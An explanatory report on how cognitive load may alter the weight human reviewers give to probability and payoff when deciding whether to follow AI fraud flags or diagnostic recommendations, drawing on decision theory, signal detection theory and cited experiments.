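# How cognitive load changes the way human reviewers weigh probability and payoff when checking AI recommendations

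## What a reviewer weighs when checking an AI recommendation

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision and leave the final word to a person. For example, a bank's software flags a payment and an analyst decides whether to block it, or a program marks a spot on a scan and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. The AI is sometimes wrong, and the reviewer often cannot tell when. The reviewer's decision therefore depends on the probability that the recommendation is right in this case and on the payoff, meaning what each right or wrong decision gains or loses. Cognitive load is any demand on attention and memory that leaves less capacity for the decision, and it may change how much weight a reviewer gives to probability or payoff. To judge whether it does, we need to know how a reviewer without that load should decide.

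### The threshold

Suppose an AI screens payments and flags some as fraud. For each flag, the reviewer can follow the AI and block the payment, or ignore the flag and let the payment through. Letting a fraudulent payment through costs 100, blocking an honest one costs 20 (an annoyed customer, a phone call, perhaps a lost sale), and correct decisions cost nothing. The probability that the flag is right is p.

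The expected loss of a choice is the cost of the mistake it risks, multiplied by the probability of that mistake. Following the flag is a mistake only if the payment is honest, so its expected loss is 20(1 − p). Ignoring the flag is a mistake only if the payment is a fraud, so its expected loss is 100p. Following is the better choice when

100p > 20(1 − p), which simplifies to 120p > 20, or p > 1/6.

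That figure, about 0.17, is the threshold probability above which following the AI has the lower expected loss. The following examples show one flag above the threshold and one below it.

| Probability that the flag is right | Expected loss from following | Expected loss from ignoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20 × 0.70 = 14 | 100 × 0.30 = 30 | Follow |
| 0.10 | 20 × 0.90 = 18 | 100 × 0.10 = 10 | Ignore |

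Both flags are more likely to be wrong than right. A reviewer who blocks every payment with a 0.30 flag will block an honest customer seven times in ten, but blocking is still the right choice because a missed fraud costs five times as much as a needless block.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and changing that ratio can move it a long way. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a detector that raised 1,331 flags, of which 1,141 (about 86%) were right. Under one of the paper's cost weightings, acting on a flag is worthwhile only if the flag has a better than 13/14 chance (about 93%) of being right, which is equivalent to counting one false alarm as heavily as 13 missed frauds. With that weighting, acting on all the flags would save 1,141 units and cost 190 × 13 = 2,470. With the costs of the example above, the same flags, still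 86% right, would save 114,100 and cost 3,800.

The threshold also depends on whether the AI flags a payment or clears it. If the AI clears a payment, the reviewer risks losing 100 by following the recommendation and 20 by rejecting it, so the probability that the all-clear is right must be above 5/6 to justify following it. A 70% chance of being right is therefore more than enough for a flag but too low for an all-clear. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) derives the same asymmetry for when a model should hand a case to a person, showing that no single cutoff can work for both kinds of output when costs are unequal.

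The decision can reverse depending on whose costs the reviewer counts. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025). A bank that counted only its own 15% would put the cost of a missed fraud at 15 and the threshold at 20/35, or 0.57, so its reviewers would ignore both flags in the table.

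(Reviewers usually have a further option, to cross-check by looking at more evidence first, which pays only when the check costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.)

### Two shortcuts and their costs

A reviewer who disregards payoffs and asks only whether a flag is more likely right than wrong is in effect using a threshold of one half. Both flags fall below it, so the reviewer ignores both. That is correct at 0.10, but at 0.30 it is a mistake that adds 16 to the expected loss. A second reviewer disregards probability, remembers only that missing a fraud is the worse mistake, and so follows both flags. This is correct at 0.30 but adds 8 to the expected loss at 0.10, where the flag should have been ignored.

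The weight of a factor is how strongly a decision changes when that factor changes, and each of these reviewers gives one factor a weight of zero. Most people seem to fall somewhere in between, even when nothing distracts them. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) cites many detection experiments in which people adjusted too little to how common the signal was and to the payoffs. This happened in quality control, military target detection and the reading of dental images. A reviewer who gives too little weight to either factor under load may therefore do the same without load, so measuring the effect of load requires comparing the same task with and without it.

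The shortcuts are also easy to confuse with other habits. A reviewer who ignores both flags may be disregarding payoffs, or may have stopped acting on the AI's flags altogether. The second habit is a default shift, a general move towards accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendations whatever the probability and payoff. Adding a third flag with a probability of 0.90 would distinguish the two, because only a reviewer who disregards payoffs would follow it. Experiments that aim to measure the weights therefore have to vary the probability and the payoff over a wide range.

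Inconsistency can also increase a reviewer's losses. When a run of flags all have the same p and the reviewer has nothing else to go on, the best response is to follow every flag if p is above the threshold and none if it is below. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, contrast this with probability matching, in which people follow a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that are right. At 0.30, a matcher follows 30% of the flags and has an average expected loss of 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 30 = 25.2, compared with 14 for someone who follows them all and 22 for someone who tosses a coin. At 0.10, matching raises the expected loss only slightly, from 10 for following none to 10.8. The harm from inconsistency therefore depends on where the flags lie relative to the threshold.

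### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

A reviewer who knows only that the AI raised a flag should set p equal to the predictive value of the AI's flags. Manzey and colleagues define this value for alarms as the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and false alarms. For all-clears, it is the number of correct all-clears divided by the total number of all-clears. Both values depend on the quality of the detector and on the base rate, which is how common the event being looked for is among all cases.

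In this example, an AI checks 100,000 payments and flags 90% of frauds and 1% of honest payments. The table shows its results in two settings that differ only in how common fraud is.

| | Fraud is 1 in 100 | Fraud is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 10 |
| Honest payments flagged | 990 | 999 |
| Honest payments cleared | 98,010 | 98,901 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 8% |
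| Share of all-clears that are right | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The AI detects fraud equally well in both columns, but with the example's costs, the reviewer should follow its flags only in the first setting. In the second, a flagged payment has an 8% chance of being fraudulent, well below the threshold of 1/6. Honest payments there outnumber frauds by 999 to 1, so even a 1% false alarm rate produces eleven times as many false alarms as hits. A reviewer who hears that the system "catches 90% of fraud" and takes p to be 0.90 has mistaken the hit rate for the predictive value.

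Actual payment fraud is rarer still. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) gives a central bank figure of around nine million fraudulent transactions in the euro area in the second half of 2025. Banque de France's *Payments statistics* reports 83.5 billion non-cash payments there in the same period, so roughly one payment in 9,000 was fraudulent. At that base rate, about one in a hundred of the imagined AI's flags would be right. To raise that share above the threshold of 1/6, the AI would have to flag fewer than about one honest payment in 2,000.

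Larger losses would also change the answer. If a needless block still costs €20, a fraud has to cost a little over €2,000 before it makes sense to block a payment on a flag that is right one time in a hundred. The average fraudulent credit transfer in the euro area was worth €1,800 and the average fraudulent card payment around €100, Cyprus Mail reports. Blocking the transfer is therefore close to break-even, and blocking the card payment is not worthwhile. This assumes, too simply, that both kinds of fraud are equally common. A reviewer with a queue of mixed payments has to change the payoff for each case and adjust p for anything the case reveals, such as an unusual payee or amount.

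### Kinds of cognitive load

"Load" covers several conditions, and a reviewer may experience all of them in one shift. Time pressure leaves less time for each case. Workload from other tasks, such as answering the phone, divides the reviewer's attention. Memory load comes from having to remember information while deciding, such as account details from a previous screen. Fatigue builds up over hours and may persist after a gap in the queue.

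There is no strong reason to expect these kinds of load to affect the fraud decision in the same way. To make it properly, the reviewer must read the probability, recall both costs, multiply each cost by its probability, and compare the results. A deadline may cut this sequence short, so that the reviewer acts on whatever came first. Memory load leaves time to read everything but makes it harder to remember the 14 while working out the 30. When the reviewer has other tasks, every minute of cross-checking takes time from them, so checking less may be sensible. Fatigue might make the reviewer unwilling to do the calculation, or make the answers erratic. These mechanisms are conjectures, but they show why a result for one kind of load may not apply to another.

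In a workplace, one kind of load can also add to another. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, puts alerts in a queue where each one expires if no analyst reaches it in time. A review takes a median of six minutes. In the half-staffed scenario, three analysts face enough alerts to occupy about five, so extra workload directly increases time pressure. The simulator's review times and accuracy are assumptions, and it sets accuracy by the type of fraud. Its analysts catch 85% of account takeovers but 55% of scams in which a fraudster talks the victim into paying. A growing queue therefore causes more alerts to expire but doesn't make the analysts' judgment worse. The simulator can't show whether real analysts would stay as accurate.

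The most direct comparison of different loads is a laboratory experiment, *The Effects of Different Cognitive Manipulations on Decision Making* (Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta, 2017). In it, 120 people did arithmetic, solved logic puzzles, chose between a sure sum and a gamble, and made decisions about sharing money. Each person worked under five conditions: without load, while remembering an eight-digit number, while remembering a pattern of dots, while listening for repeated letters, and with only three to five seconds to answer. On the first three tasks, all four loads led to more mistakes and fewer gambles. The short deadline had the strongest effect, followed by the number and the letters, which had effects of similar size, and then the dots.

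The deadline also produced more errors on the very easy questions included as a check, especially those about simple patterns. Some of its larger effect may therefore come from people failing to finish a thought, which reduces choice consistency (how reliably a person makes the same choice in the same situation) without necessarily changing the weights. The published version, *On the consistency of cognitive load* (Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta, 2021), stresses the similarity across techniques and reports that people whose arithmetic suffered most from remembering a number were also the most affected by the other loads. That is decent evidence that memory load and time pressure affect people in partly the same way. The experiment did not test fatigue, and it cannot separate the weight on probability from the weight on payoff because it varied the payoffs but fixed every gamble at 50-50.

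### Stated and learned probabilities

A reviewer can learn a probability from the screen ("30% likely to be fraud") or form an impression of it from past flags. Psychologists call the first description and the second experience, and people treat rare events differently in the two cases. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, illustrate this with a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the probabilities take the sure loss, as if the 10% were larger than it is, while most who learn them by drawing repeated samples take the gamble, as if it were smaller. Across many such experiments, when the rare event had a probability of 5% or less, the two groups' choices differed by 13.3 percentage points on average.

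When fraud flags are right one time in a hundred, a reviewer who reads "1%" may block too often, while one who has worked through weeks of false alarms may release too often. Small samples add to the problem, because someone who has handled ten flags, each with a 10% chance of being right, has about a one in three chance of having seen no fraud at all.

Learning from experience also requires finding out what happened. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. People who then saw the correct answers followed the always-right AI 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right AI 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, so they had not learned which was which.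 Fraud reviewers are often closer to the group without feedback, since a missed fraud may come to light only when the customer complains, perhaps to a different department.

Stating the reliability does not fully make up for missing feedback. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) tested people who sorted phishing emails with the help of an automated detector. Feedback brought both their behaviour and their reported trust closer to the detector's actual reliability, while a description of the reliability raised only their reported trust. Both experiments varied the accuracy of the aid and what people knew about it, but neither was designed to vary load or payoff. Load could plausibly affect the two sources of p differently. Reviewers have to read a stated figure and combine it with the payoffs while deciding,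 when a busy reviewer has least attention to spare. An impression from past cases is already in memory and takes little effort to use, even when it is wrong.

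## The best response in theory, and the cost of checking

So far, the reviewer in the fraud example has had only the AI's flag as evidence. Most reviewers also have evidence of their own, such as an unusual payee or a faint shadow on a scan, and they can spend time looking for more. Signal detection theory describes how to use the evidence they have, and models that account for the effort of paying attention describe when it is worth looking for more.

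### Evidence and the cutoff

Suppose a reviewer forms some level of suspicion about each payment. Suspicion is low on average for legitimate payments and higher for frauds, and it follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. The curves overlap, so a middling level of suspicion could come from either group. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 who flags every payment above the midpoint between the averages sorts 69% of payments correctly. With a d′ of 3, the figure is 93%.

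That line is the cutoff, and the reviewer treats everything above it as fraud. (The cutoff is a position on the scale of suspicion, whereas the threshold is a probability.) Lowering the cutoff catches more frauds but also blocks more honest customers. Load could lower d′, for example by making the reviewer overlook details, or it could move the cutoff. Only a change in the cutoff would mean that the reviewer weighs probability and payoff differently.

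The best cutoff depends on the likelihood ratio, β, which is how many times more often frauds than honest payments produce a given impression. If P is the base rate and correct decisions cost nothing, the reviewer should block a payment when β exceeds

β* = (1 − P)/P × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

The first factor contains the base rate and the second contains the payoff. The formula is the threshold rule in another form. The odds that a payment is fraudulent are β × P/(1 − P), and they must exceed the cost ratio. In the fraud example, where the costs are 20 and 100, the odds must be better than 1 to 5, a probability of 1/6.

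If zero on the scale is halfway between the two averages, the best cutoff is c* = (ln β*)/d′. Because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the base rate and the payoff have additive effects on the cutoff, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes. If one payment in 100 is fraudulent, the base rate contributes ln 99, or 4.6, and the cost ratio contributes ln(1/5), or −1.6, so ln β* is 3.0. A reviewer with a d′ of 1 should block only payments at least three standard deviations above the midpoint, which fewer than 1% of frauds reach. With a d′ of 3, the cutoff falls to 1.0, and about 69% of frauds lie above it.

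### One cutoff after an alert, another after silence

An AI's output changes the probability of fraud before the reviewer looks at anything else, so it should also change the cutoff. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the human and the aid each have a d′ of 1, a signal is present half the time, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Working alone, the human has a β* of 1/2 and a best cutoff of ln(1/2), or −0.693.

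The aid's cutoff is −0.3, so it raises an alert for 79% of signals and 42% of non-signals. An alert multiplies β* by 0.42/0.79, which lowers the reviewer's cutoff by 0.628. Silence multiplies β* by 0.58/0.21, which raises the cutoff by 1.006.

| What the aid does | Probability of a signal before the human looks | Human's best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Alert | 0.65 | −1.321 |
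| No alert | 0.27 | 0.313 |

The human needs less evidence to conclude that there is a signal when the aid gives an alert, and more when the aid is silent.

The gap between the last two cutoffs is 1.634. The payoffs do not affect it, because they contribute the same −0.693 to both cutoffs and cancel out in the subtraction. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoffs would fall to −2.930 and −1.297 but still be 1.634 apart. The gap depends on how well the aid's alerts and silences separate signals from non-signals. On the scale of suspicion, it is also divided by the human's own d′, which is 1 here, so a more sensitive reviewer would move the cutoff less. A change in payoffs should therefore shift both cutoffs by the same amount, while a change in the AI's quality should change the gap between them.

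### What the pair can gain, and how wrong weights lose it

If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 2, a human who works alone with the best cutoff in Meyer and Kuchar's example loses 0.405 per case on average. Someone who follows the aid every time loses more, 0.422. Using the two cutoffs in the table reduces the loss to 0.345, about 15% less than the human loses alone. The aid therefore helps only someone who gives it roughly the right weight.

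Meyer and Kuchar express the gain as the d′ of the pair, which is about 1.3 at best when the human and the aid each have a d′ of 1. It would be 1.41 if the aid gave its full evidence instead of a yes or no. The gain is smaller when one is better than the other. A human with a d′ of 1 reaches only 1.08 with an aid of 0.5, and 2.06 with an aid of 2, which is hardly better than the aid alone. The pair's d′ is approximately the square root of d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 d′H d′A, where H is the human and A the aid. These figures assume that the human and the aid err independently. A reviewer and an AI that both work from the same transaction record will often be wrong about the same payments, so their joint gain will be smaller.

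If a reviewer gives the aid too little weight, the pair's performance falls towards the reviewer's own level, and too much weight moves it towards the aid's. Relying too much on a weak aid can therefore leave the reviewer worse off than having no aid, while relying on it too little does no great harm. With a strong aid, a reviewer who gives it too little weight overrules good advice, and the pair does worse than the aid would alone. If load makes reviewers follow the aid more, the effect on errors will depend on whether the reviewer or the aid is the better detector.

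### Cutoffs that move too little

People tend to adjust too little to base rates and payoffs, which psychologists call sluggish beta. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured this tendency separately for probability and payoff. They showed 319 people two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds and asked which square held more dots. On some trials, a cue stated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The best shift in the cutoff is the same for both cues, because each changes β* by a factor of three.

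The typical cutoff moved about three quarters of the way to its best position after a probability cue, but only about a third of the way after a reward cue. Nobody had a second task, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. (The stated probability was somewhat too high, since the favoured side was correct on 66% of trials and not 75%. People received no feedback that would have exposed this, and their cutoffs were the same in both halves of the experiment.)

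So payoff can have much less weight than probability even before any load is added. Suppose the fraud reviewer gave the 5-to-1 cost ratio only a third of its proper weight, measured on the logarithmic scale. The threshold would rise from 0.17 to 0.37, and the reviewer would wrongly ignore the flag that had a 0.30 probability of being fraud. This is only an illustration, because judging dots is very different from reviewing fraud. But it suggests a difficulty for experiments on load, because if people hardly respond to payoffs without load, adding load can't reduce that response much.

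People are similarly sluggish in responding to information from an aid. Meyer and Kuchar describe two studies of a simulated production task in which a red or green light served as a warning. People gave more weight to better warnings, though usually less than the warnings deserved, and they kept responding to lights that were unrelated to the state of the system. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People's use of the aid was close to optimal at 60% and far from it at the higher levels. The result at 60% reflected their usual reluctance to rely on aids, which happened to suit one that deserved little weight, rather than especially good judgment of that aid.

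*Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. People fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. A harder task lowers a person's own d′, which is a reason to rely more on the aid, but people did not rely on it enough. This kind of difficulty differs from cognitive load because it makes the evidence worse without taking attention away from it.

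### When a cross-check pays for itself

Suppose the fraud reviewer can phone the customer and learn for certain whether the payment is legitimate. On a quiet day the call costs 5. On a busy day it takes just as long but delays more urgent work, so it costs 16.

| Probability that the flag is right | Expected loss from following | Expected loss from ignoring | Best choice if a check costs 5 | Best choice if a check costs 16 |
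|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14 | 30 | Check | Follow |
| 0.10 | 18 | 10 | Check | Ignore |

A perfect check removes the loss left by the best unchecked decision, so it is worth up to 14 for the first flag and up to 10 for the second. Its value peaks at 16.7 for a flag exactly at the threshold, where following and ignoring are equally bad. If a check costs 5, the reviewer should check every flag with a probability between 0.05 and 0.75. If it costs 16, that range shrinks to 0.16–0.20.

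Less checking under load can therefore be the right response. A bank whose analysts make fewer calls on busy days cannot conclude that their judgment has got worse without knowing what else they did with the time. It also matters who benefits from the skipped calls. The bank benefits too if analysts use the time for more urgent alerts, but if they skip calls because they are tired and calls are unpleasant, only the analysts benefit and the bank has to deal with the extra errors.

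The change in checking also alters the pattern of final decisions. A reviewer who checks everything blocks only the real frauds, 30% of the payments with the first kind of flag and 10% of those with the second. A reviewer who has rightly stopped checking blocks every payment with the first kind of flag and none with the second. The final decisions respond far more strongly to the stated probability, although the reviewer values everything except time as before. Researchers who recorded only whether people blocked the payment could mistake this for an increase in the weight reviewers give to probability.

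Doubling both error costs would help show whether a reviewer under load is still weighing payoffs. The threshold would stay at 1/6, but the best unchecked losses would rise to 28 and 20. Both exceed 16, so the reviewer should start checking again, even on a busy day. A reviewer who keeps skipping the calls is giving payoff too little weight or has misjudged what a call would save.

Checks can also be wrong. If the call gives the right answer only 80% of the time, checking at a cost of 5 has a total expected loss of 13.8 for the first flag, barely better than following it, and 10.6 for the second, worse than ignoring it. Load that makes reviewers less accurate when they check can therefore justify fewer checks, even if each one takes no longer.

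People who work with AI are commonly scored on overreliance, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) defines as failing to correct a wrong AI prediction. By that definition, the busy reviewer overrelies on 70% of the flags with a probability of 0.30, despite making the best available choice every time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing people's payoffs with those of an ideal decision-maker. It distinguishes losses due to following the AI too often or too rarely from losses due to following it in the wrong cases. This is an improvement because it weights each mistake by the payoff lost. But the ideal decision-maker uses all the available information without spending any time or effort, so a reviewer who sensibly leaves some of it unread will still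 appear to fall short.

### Attention with a price

Reviewers can check a payment in more or less depth: they can glance at it, read its history, or study it for ten minutes. In rational inattention, a theory from economics, people choose what to learn and how much, and they stop when learning more would take more effort than it is worth.

The usual version of the theory measures learning as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. If each unit of reduction costs λ, the fraud example has an exact solution. The reviewer looks into a flag only if its probability lies between two limits, and keeps looking until the evidence has pushed the probability to one of them. The upper limit is

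(1 − e^(−20/λ)) / (1 − e^(−120/λ)),

and the lower limit is the upper one multiplied by e^(−100/λ).

At a price of 20, the limits are 0.004 and 0.63. The reviewer blocks a payment once fraud is 63% likely, but releases one only when fraud is no more than 0.4% likely, because missing a fraud costs much more than blocking an honest payment. If load raises the price to 120, the limits narrow to 0.11 and 0.24. Without a further look, the reviewer then follows the 0.30 flag and ignores the 0.10 flag, just as when the phone call became too expensive.

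Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use this theory to study how people decide when a machine gives them free information that is accurate but sometimes incomplete. In their model, the machine always makes decisions more accurate overall, although it can make some kinds of error more common. It can also increase the effort people put in when they are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking.

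The fraud example shows how the second result can arise. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the cost of attention is 20, a reviewer without an AI releases every payment unread, because the probability of fraud is below the lower limit. The AI in the earlier example raises that probability to 8% for a flagged payment, which is between the limits, so the payment is now worth reading. A higher cost of attention narrows the range between the limits, which leaves more cases outside the range that the AI could move into it.

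Advice can also stop people from looking when they would have learned something useful. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) works out when this lowers the quality of the final decision, without counting the effort saved. If there are only two possibilities, such as fraud and no fraud, it never does so on average, whatever the payoffs. This is because advice that stops the reviewer from looking must have pushed the probability to or past one of the two limits above, so the reviewer is at least as sure as looking would have made them.

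That guarantee fails when there are three possibilities. In Chen and colleagues' example, 30% of patients have a mild illness, 10% have a severe one, and treatment would harm the other 60%. Treating a patient is worth 1 in the mild cases, 3 in the severe ones, and -3 in the harmful ones, while not treating is worth 0. Without an AI, the doctor finds tests worthwhile. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 per patient, and the tests cost 0.244.

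An AI then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and, for the rest, compares a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 with a two-in-three chance of losing 3. Tests no longer look worth their cost, so the doctor stops testing and treats nobody else. The decisions are now worth 0.300 per patient, 17.6% less than before. The doctor is better off overall because he or she saves the whole cost of the tests, but some patients with mild illness no longer get the treatment they would have received.

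If tests took no attention, the doctor would always run them, and decisions would be worth 0.6 with or without the AI. If tests took too much attention to be worth running, a doctor without the AI would treat nobody, and decisions would be worth zero. The AI would raise this to 0.3. The AI can do harm only between these extremes, by leading the doctor to test less or stop testing altogether. A moderately busy reviewer may therefore lose more from such advice than one who is too busy to check anything.

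Chen and colleagues find a milder problem in sorting tasks with four or more categories. Advice that a case is probably routine can draw attention towards the routine category and away from telling the serious ones apart. In their example, this lowers decision quality by 0.6%. The problem cannot arise when every correct classification is worth the same. More accurate advice does not always fix this. They show that wherever harmful advice is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it.

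### Whether reviewers know what a check is worth

These models make the demanding assumption that the decision-maker knows how the advice arises, and so knows how much a check can be expected to save. Suppose a flag has a 10% chance of being right, and a check costs 5. One reviewer mistakes the AI's 90% hit rate for the probability that the flag is right. Another has seen a long run of false alarms and puts the probability at 2%. Both expect a check to save only 2, less than it costs, so neither checks. The first follows the flag, for an expected loss of 18, and the second ignores it, for an expected loss of 10.

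By skipping the check, both reviewers also miss the information that would correct their estimates. Without such feedback, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people may not learn how reliable an AI is. Load could make this worse over time, because a reviewer who makes few checks in a busy week has a poorer idea of the AI's reliability, and may still have one after the queue has cleared.

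*Beyond the Black Box*, by the same team as *Human and Machine*, relaxes part of the assumption. The machine in its model makes mistakes, and explanations change what people believe about the machine's quality. In this model, brief explanations save effort without affecting accuracy. Fuller explanations raise accuracy by helping people reject wrong advice, but they also lead people to reject more right advice. Fuller explanations can also add to the effort when someone is short of time, has a complex task and doubts the machine.

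The evidence on whether people make these trade-offs well is mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept wrong AI answers are often weighing the effort of checking against the ease of agreeing, as the models describe. But the models also imply that people should rely more on an aid when their own evidence becomes worse or harder to obtain, and *Leaving money on the table* found the largest shortfall in that situation. In another experiment that Meyer and Kuchar describe, researchers lowered the screen contrast so that inspecting items for faults took more effort, but people responded to the aid's cues no more strongly than before.

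Sluggish beta, the tendency to underweight probability and payoffs when setting a cutoff, is a further reason for doubt. The value of a check is the expected loss it avoids, which depends on the same probability and payoffs. If payoff influences checking as little as it influenced the dot judgments of Zheng and colleagues, reviewers will check high-stakes cases too rarely even when load is low. Researchers then can't conclude that a drop in checking under load is a sensible response to checking becoming harder without also measuring whether reviewers checked the right cases before the load began.

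## How experiments measure the weight given to probability and payoff

Suppose a bank finds that its analysts follow fewer fraud flags on busy days than on quiet ones. Several different changes could produce this drop, so it doesn't show by itself how cognitive load affected their judgment. Researchers need a way to tell these changes apart and a cognitive load they can add or remove.

### Four possible effects of load

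Load may make decisions noisier. The analysts would give probability and payoff the same weight as before but make more random errors, so two identical flags would be more likely to get different decisions. Theories of noisy choice treat each decision as a comparison of options plus a random error, which could grow when the analysts have less mental capacity available.

Load may also lower the weight given to payoffs or to probability, because people under strain switch to simpler rules that leave information out. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes several such rules. Under the lexicographic rule, a reviewer considers only the most likely outcome and picks the action that does best if it happens. A payment whose flag has a 0.30 chance of being right is most likely honest, so the reviewer releases it without considering the 100 that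 a missed fraud would cost. Under the equal-weight rule, the reviewer treats all outcomes as equally likely and adds up the payoffs. Following a flag risks 20 and ignoring it risks 100, so the reviewer blocks every flagged payment.

Simple decision rules can work well. Payne and colleagues simulated choices among two to eight options and scored each rule from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (the full calculation with unlimited time). When some outcomes were much likelier than others, the lexicographic rule scored about 0.90 with roughly 40% of the full calculation's mental steps. Under the tightest limit on steps, the full calculation scored 0.2 in one setting because it ran out of time before looking at every option. Ignoring some information under a deadline can therefore be sensible, although a fraud flag involves only two actions and two outcomes, so a simple rule saves less effort there.

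Finally, load may shift reviewers' default towards accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendations in general. The theory is that people avoid mental effort and fall back on whichever response takes the least. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Kool, McGuire and colleagues had 43 people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards. Both decks posed easy questions about numbers, but one switched between two kinds of question far more often. People chose the less demanding deck 68% of the time, and the 12 who said they had noticed no difference chose it 71% of the time. The experiment involved no advice and no gambles, so it supports only the premise that people avoid effort. Which response is easiest depends on the workplace. For example, if blocking a payment the AI has flagged takes one click and releasing it requires a written reason, it is easier to accept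 the AI's recommendation.

### A model with two weights

A simple model shows how these effects would look in a reviewer's decisions. It is only an illustration, and real reviewers may depart from it. The chance of following a flag is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where

x = b + w₁ ln(p/(1 − p)) + w₂ ln(cost of a miss/cost of a false alarm).

This is the logistic function, which turns any score x into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. Here w₁ is the weight on probability, w₂ is the weight on payoff, and b is the default, a general lean towards following the AI (if positive) or rejecting it (if negative).

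When b is 0 and the two weights are equal, x is 0 exactly at the threshold of 1/6, whatever their size. Larger weights make the reviewer more consistent on either side of the threshold. Noise therefore corresponds to shrinking both weights together, while shrinking only one moves the point where the reviewer switches from ignoring to following.

The table applies the model to the fraud example, with costs of 100 and 20. The last three columns assume that half the flags have a probability of 0.30 and the other half have a probability of 0.10.

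| Reviewer | Follows at 0.30 | Follows at 0.10 | Agrees with the AI overall | Decisions that turn out correct | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No load: b = 0, both weights 2 | 82% | 24% | 53% | 54% | 14.4 |
| More noise: both weights 1 | 68% | 36% | 52% | 52% | 16.0 |
| Payoff weight 0 | 16% | 1% | 8% | 76% | 18.8 |
| Probability weight 0 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 22% | 16.2 |
| Default shift: b = 1, both weights 2 | 93% | 46% | 69% | 43% | 14.4 |

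None of the overall scores is sufficient on its own. Noise barely changes how often the reviewer agrees with the AI. Because most of these flags are wrong, the reviewer who disregards payoffs is correct far more often than the reviewer without load, but has the highest expected loss in the table. The default shift leaves the average loss at 14.4, because following more flags lowers the loss at 0.30 about as much as it raises it at 0.10.

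Different causes can also produce the same score. If the weight on probability fell from 2 to 1.46 and nothing else changed, the reviewer would agree with the AI 69% of the time, the same as the reviewer with the default shift. The two would differ slightly on individual flags, with the first following them 88% and 50% of the time and the second 93% and 46%. An experiment would need many decisions to detect that difference. Including a much weaker flag, with a probability of 0.02, would also help, because the first reviewer would follow it 8% of the time and the second 3%.

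### What an experiment has to vary

If the costs are always 100 and 20, the payoff term never changes, and no amount of data can separate it from the default. A reviewer who ignores payoffs makes exactly the same choices as one who weighs both factors fully but has a strong lean against the AI (b = −3.2). Their choices differ only when the costs change. If a missed fraud also costs 20, the first reviewer still follows 16% of the flags with a probability of 0.30, while the second follows about 1%. Similarly, a study can't estimate the weight on probability if every recommendation is equally likely to be right.

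The two factors also have to vary independently. If the expensive frauds always come with the more reliable flags, a reviewer who responds only to cost looks the same as one who responds only to reliability. Every combination has to appear under both low and high load, so the smallest design has two probabilities, two cost ratios and two levels of load, which makes eight kinds of case.

The Columbia Card Task comes close to this, although it does not impose cognitive load. People decide how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. One, two or three of the cards lose a large number of points, and the rest win points. The number of losing cards, the size of the gain and the size of the loss vary over 54 scored rounds. In *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing*, Markiewicz and Kubińska (2015) used this task and ran a separate regression for each person to see how much each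 factor changed the number of cards that person turned over.

In a worked example, changing the number of losing cards moved one person's choice by up to 2.33 cards, changing the gain by up to 0.85 and changing the loss by up to 0.50. Dividing each figure by the total of 3.68 gives relative weights of 63%, 23% and 14%. But relative weights always add up to 100%, so they can't be used to detect noise. If load halved all three responses, the percentages would stay the same. Researchers also have to report how much of the person's behaviour the three factors explain, which was 37% in this example.

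When people chose the number of cards in advance, they took all three factors into account. When they turned the cards one at a time and saw each result, they relied mostly on probability. This difference concerns emotion and feedback, and the experiment did not vary cognitive load. The task's design may also have contributed, because it places the losing cards at the end of the scored rounds, so people seldom see a loss and have little reason to think about its size.

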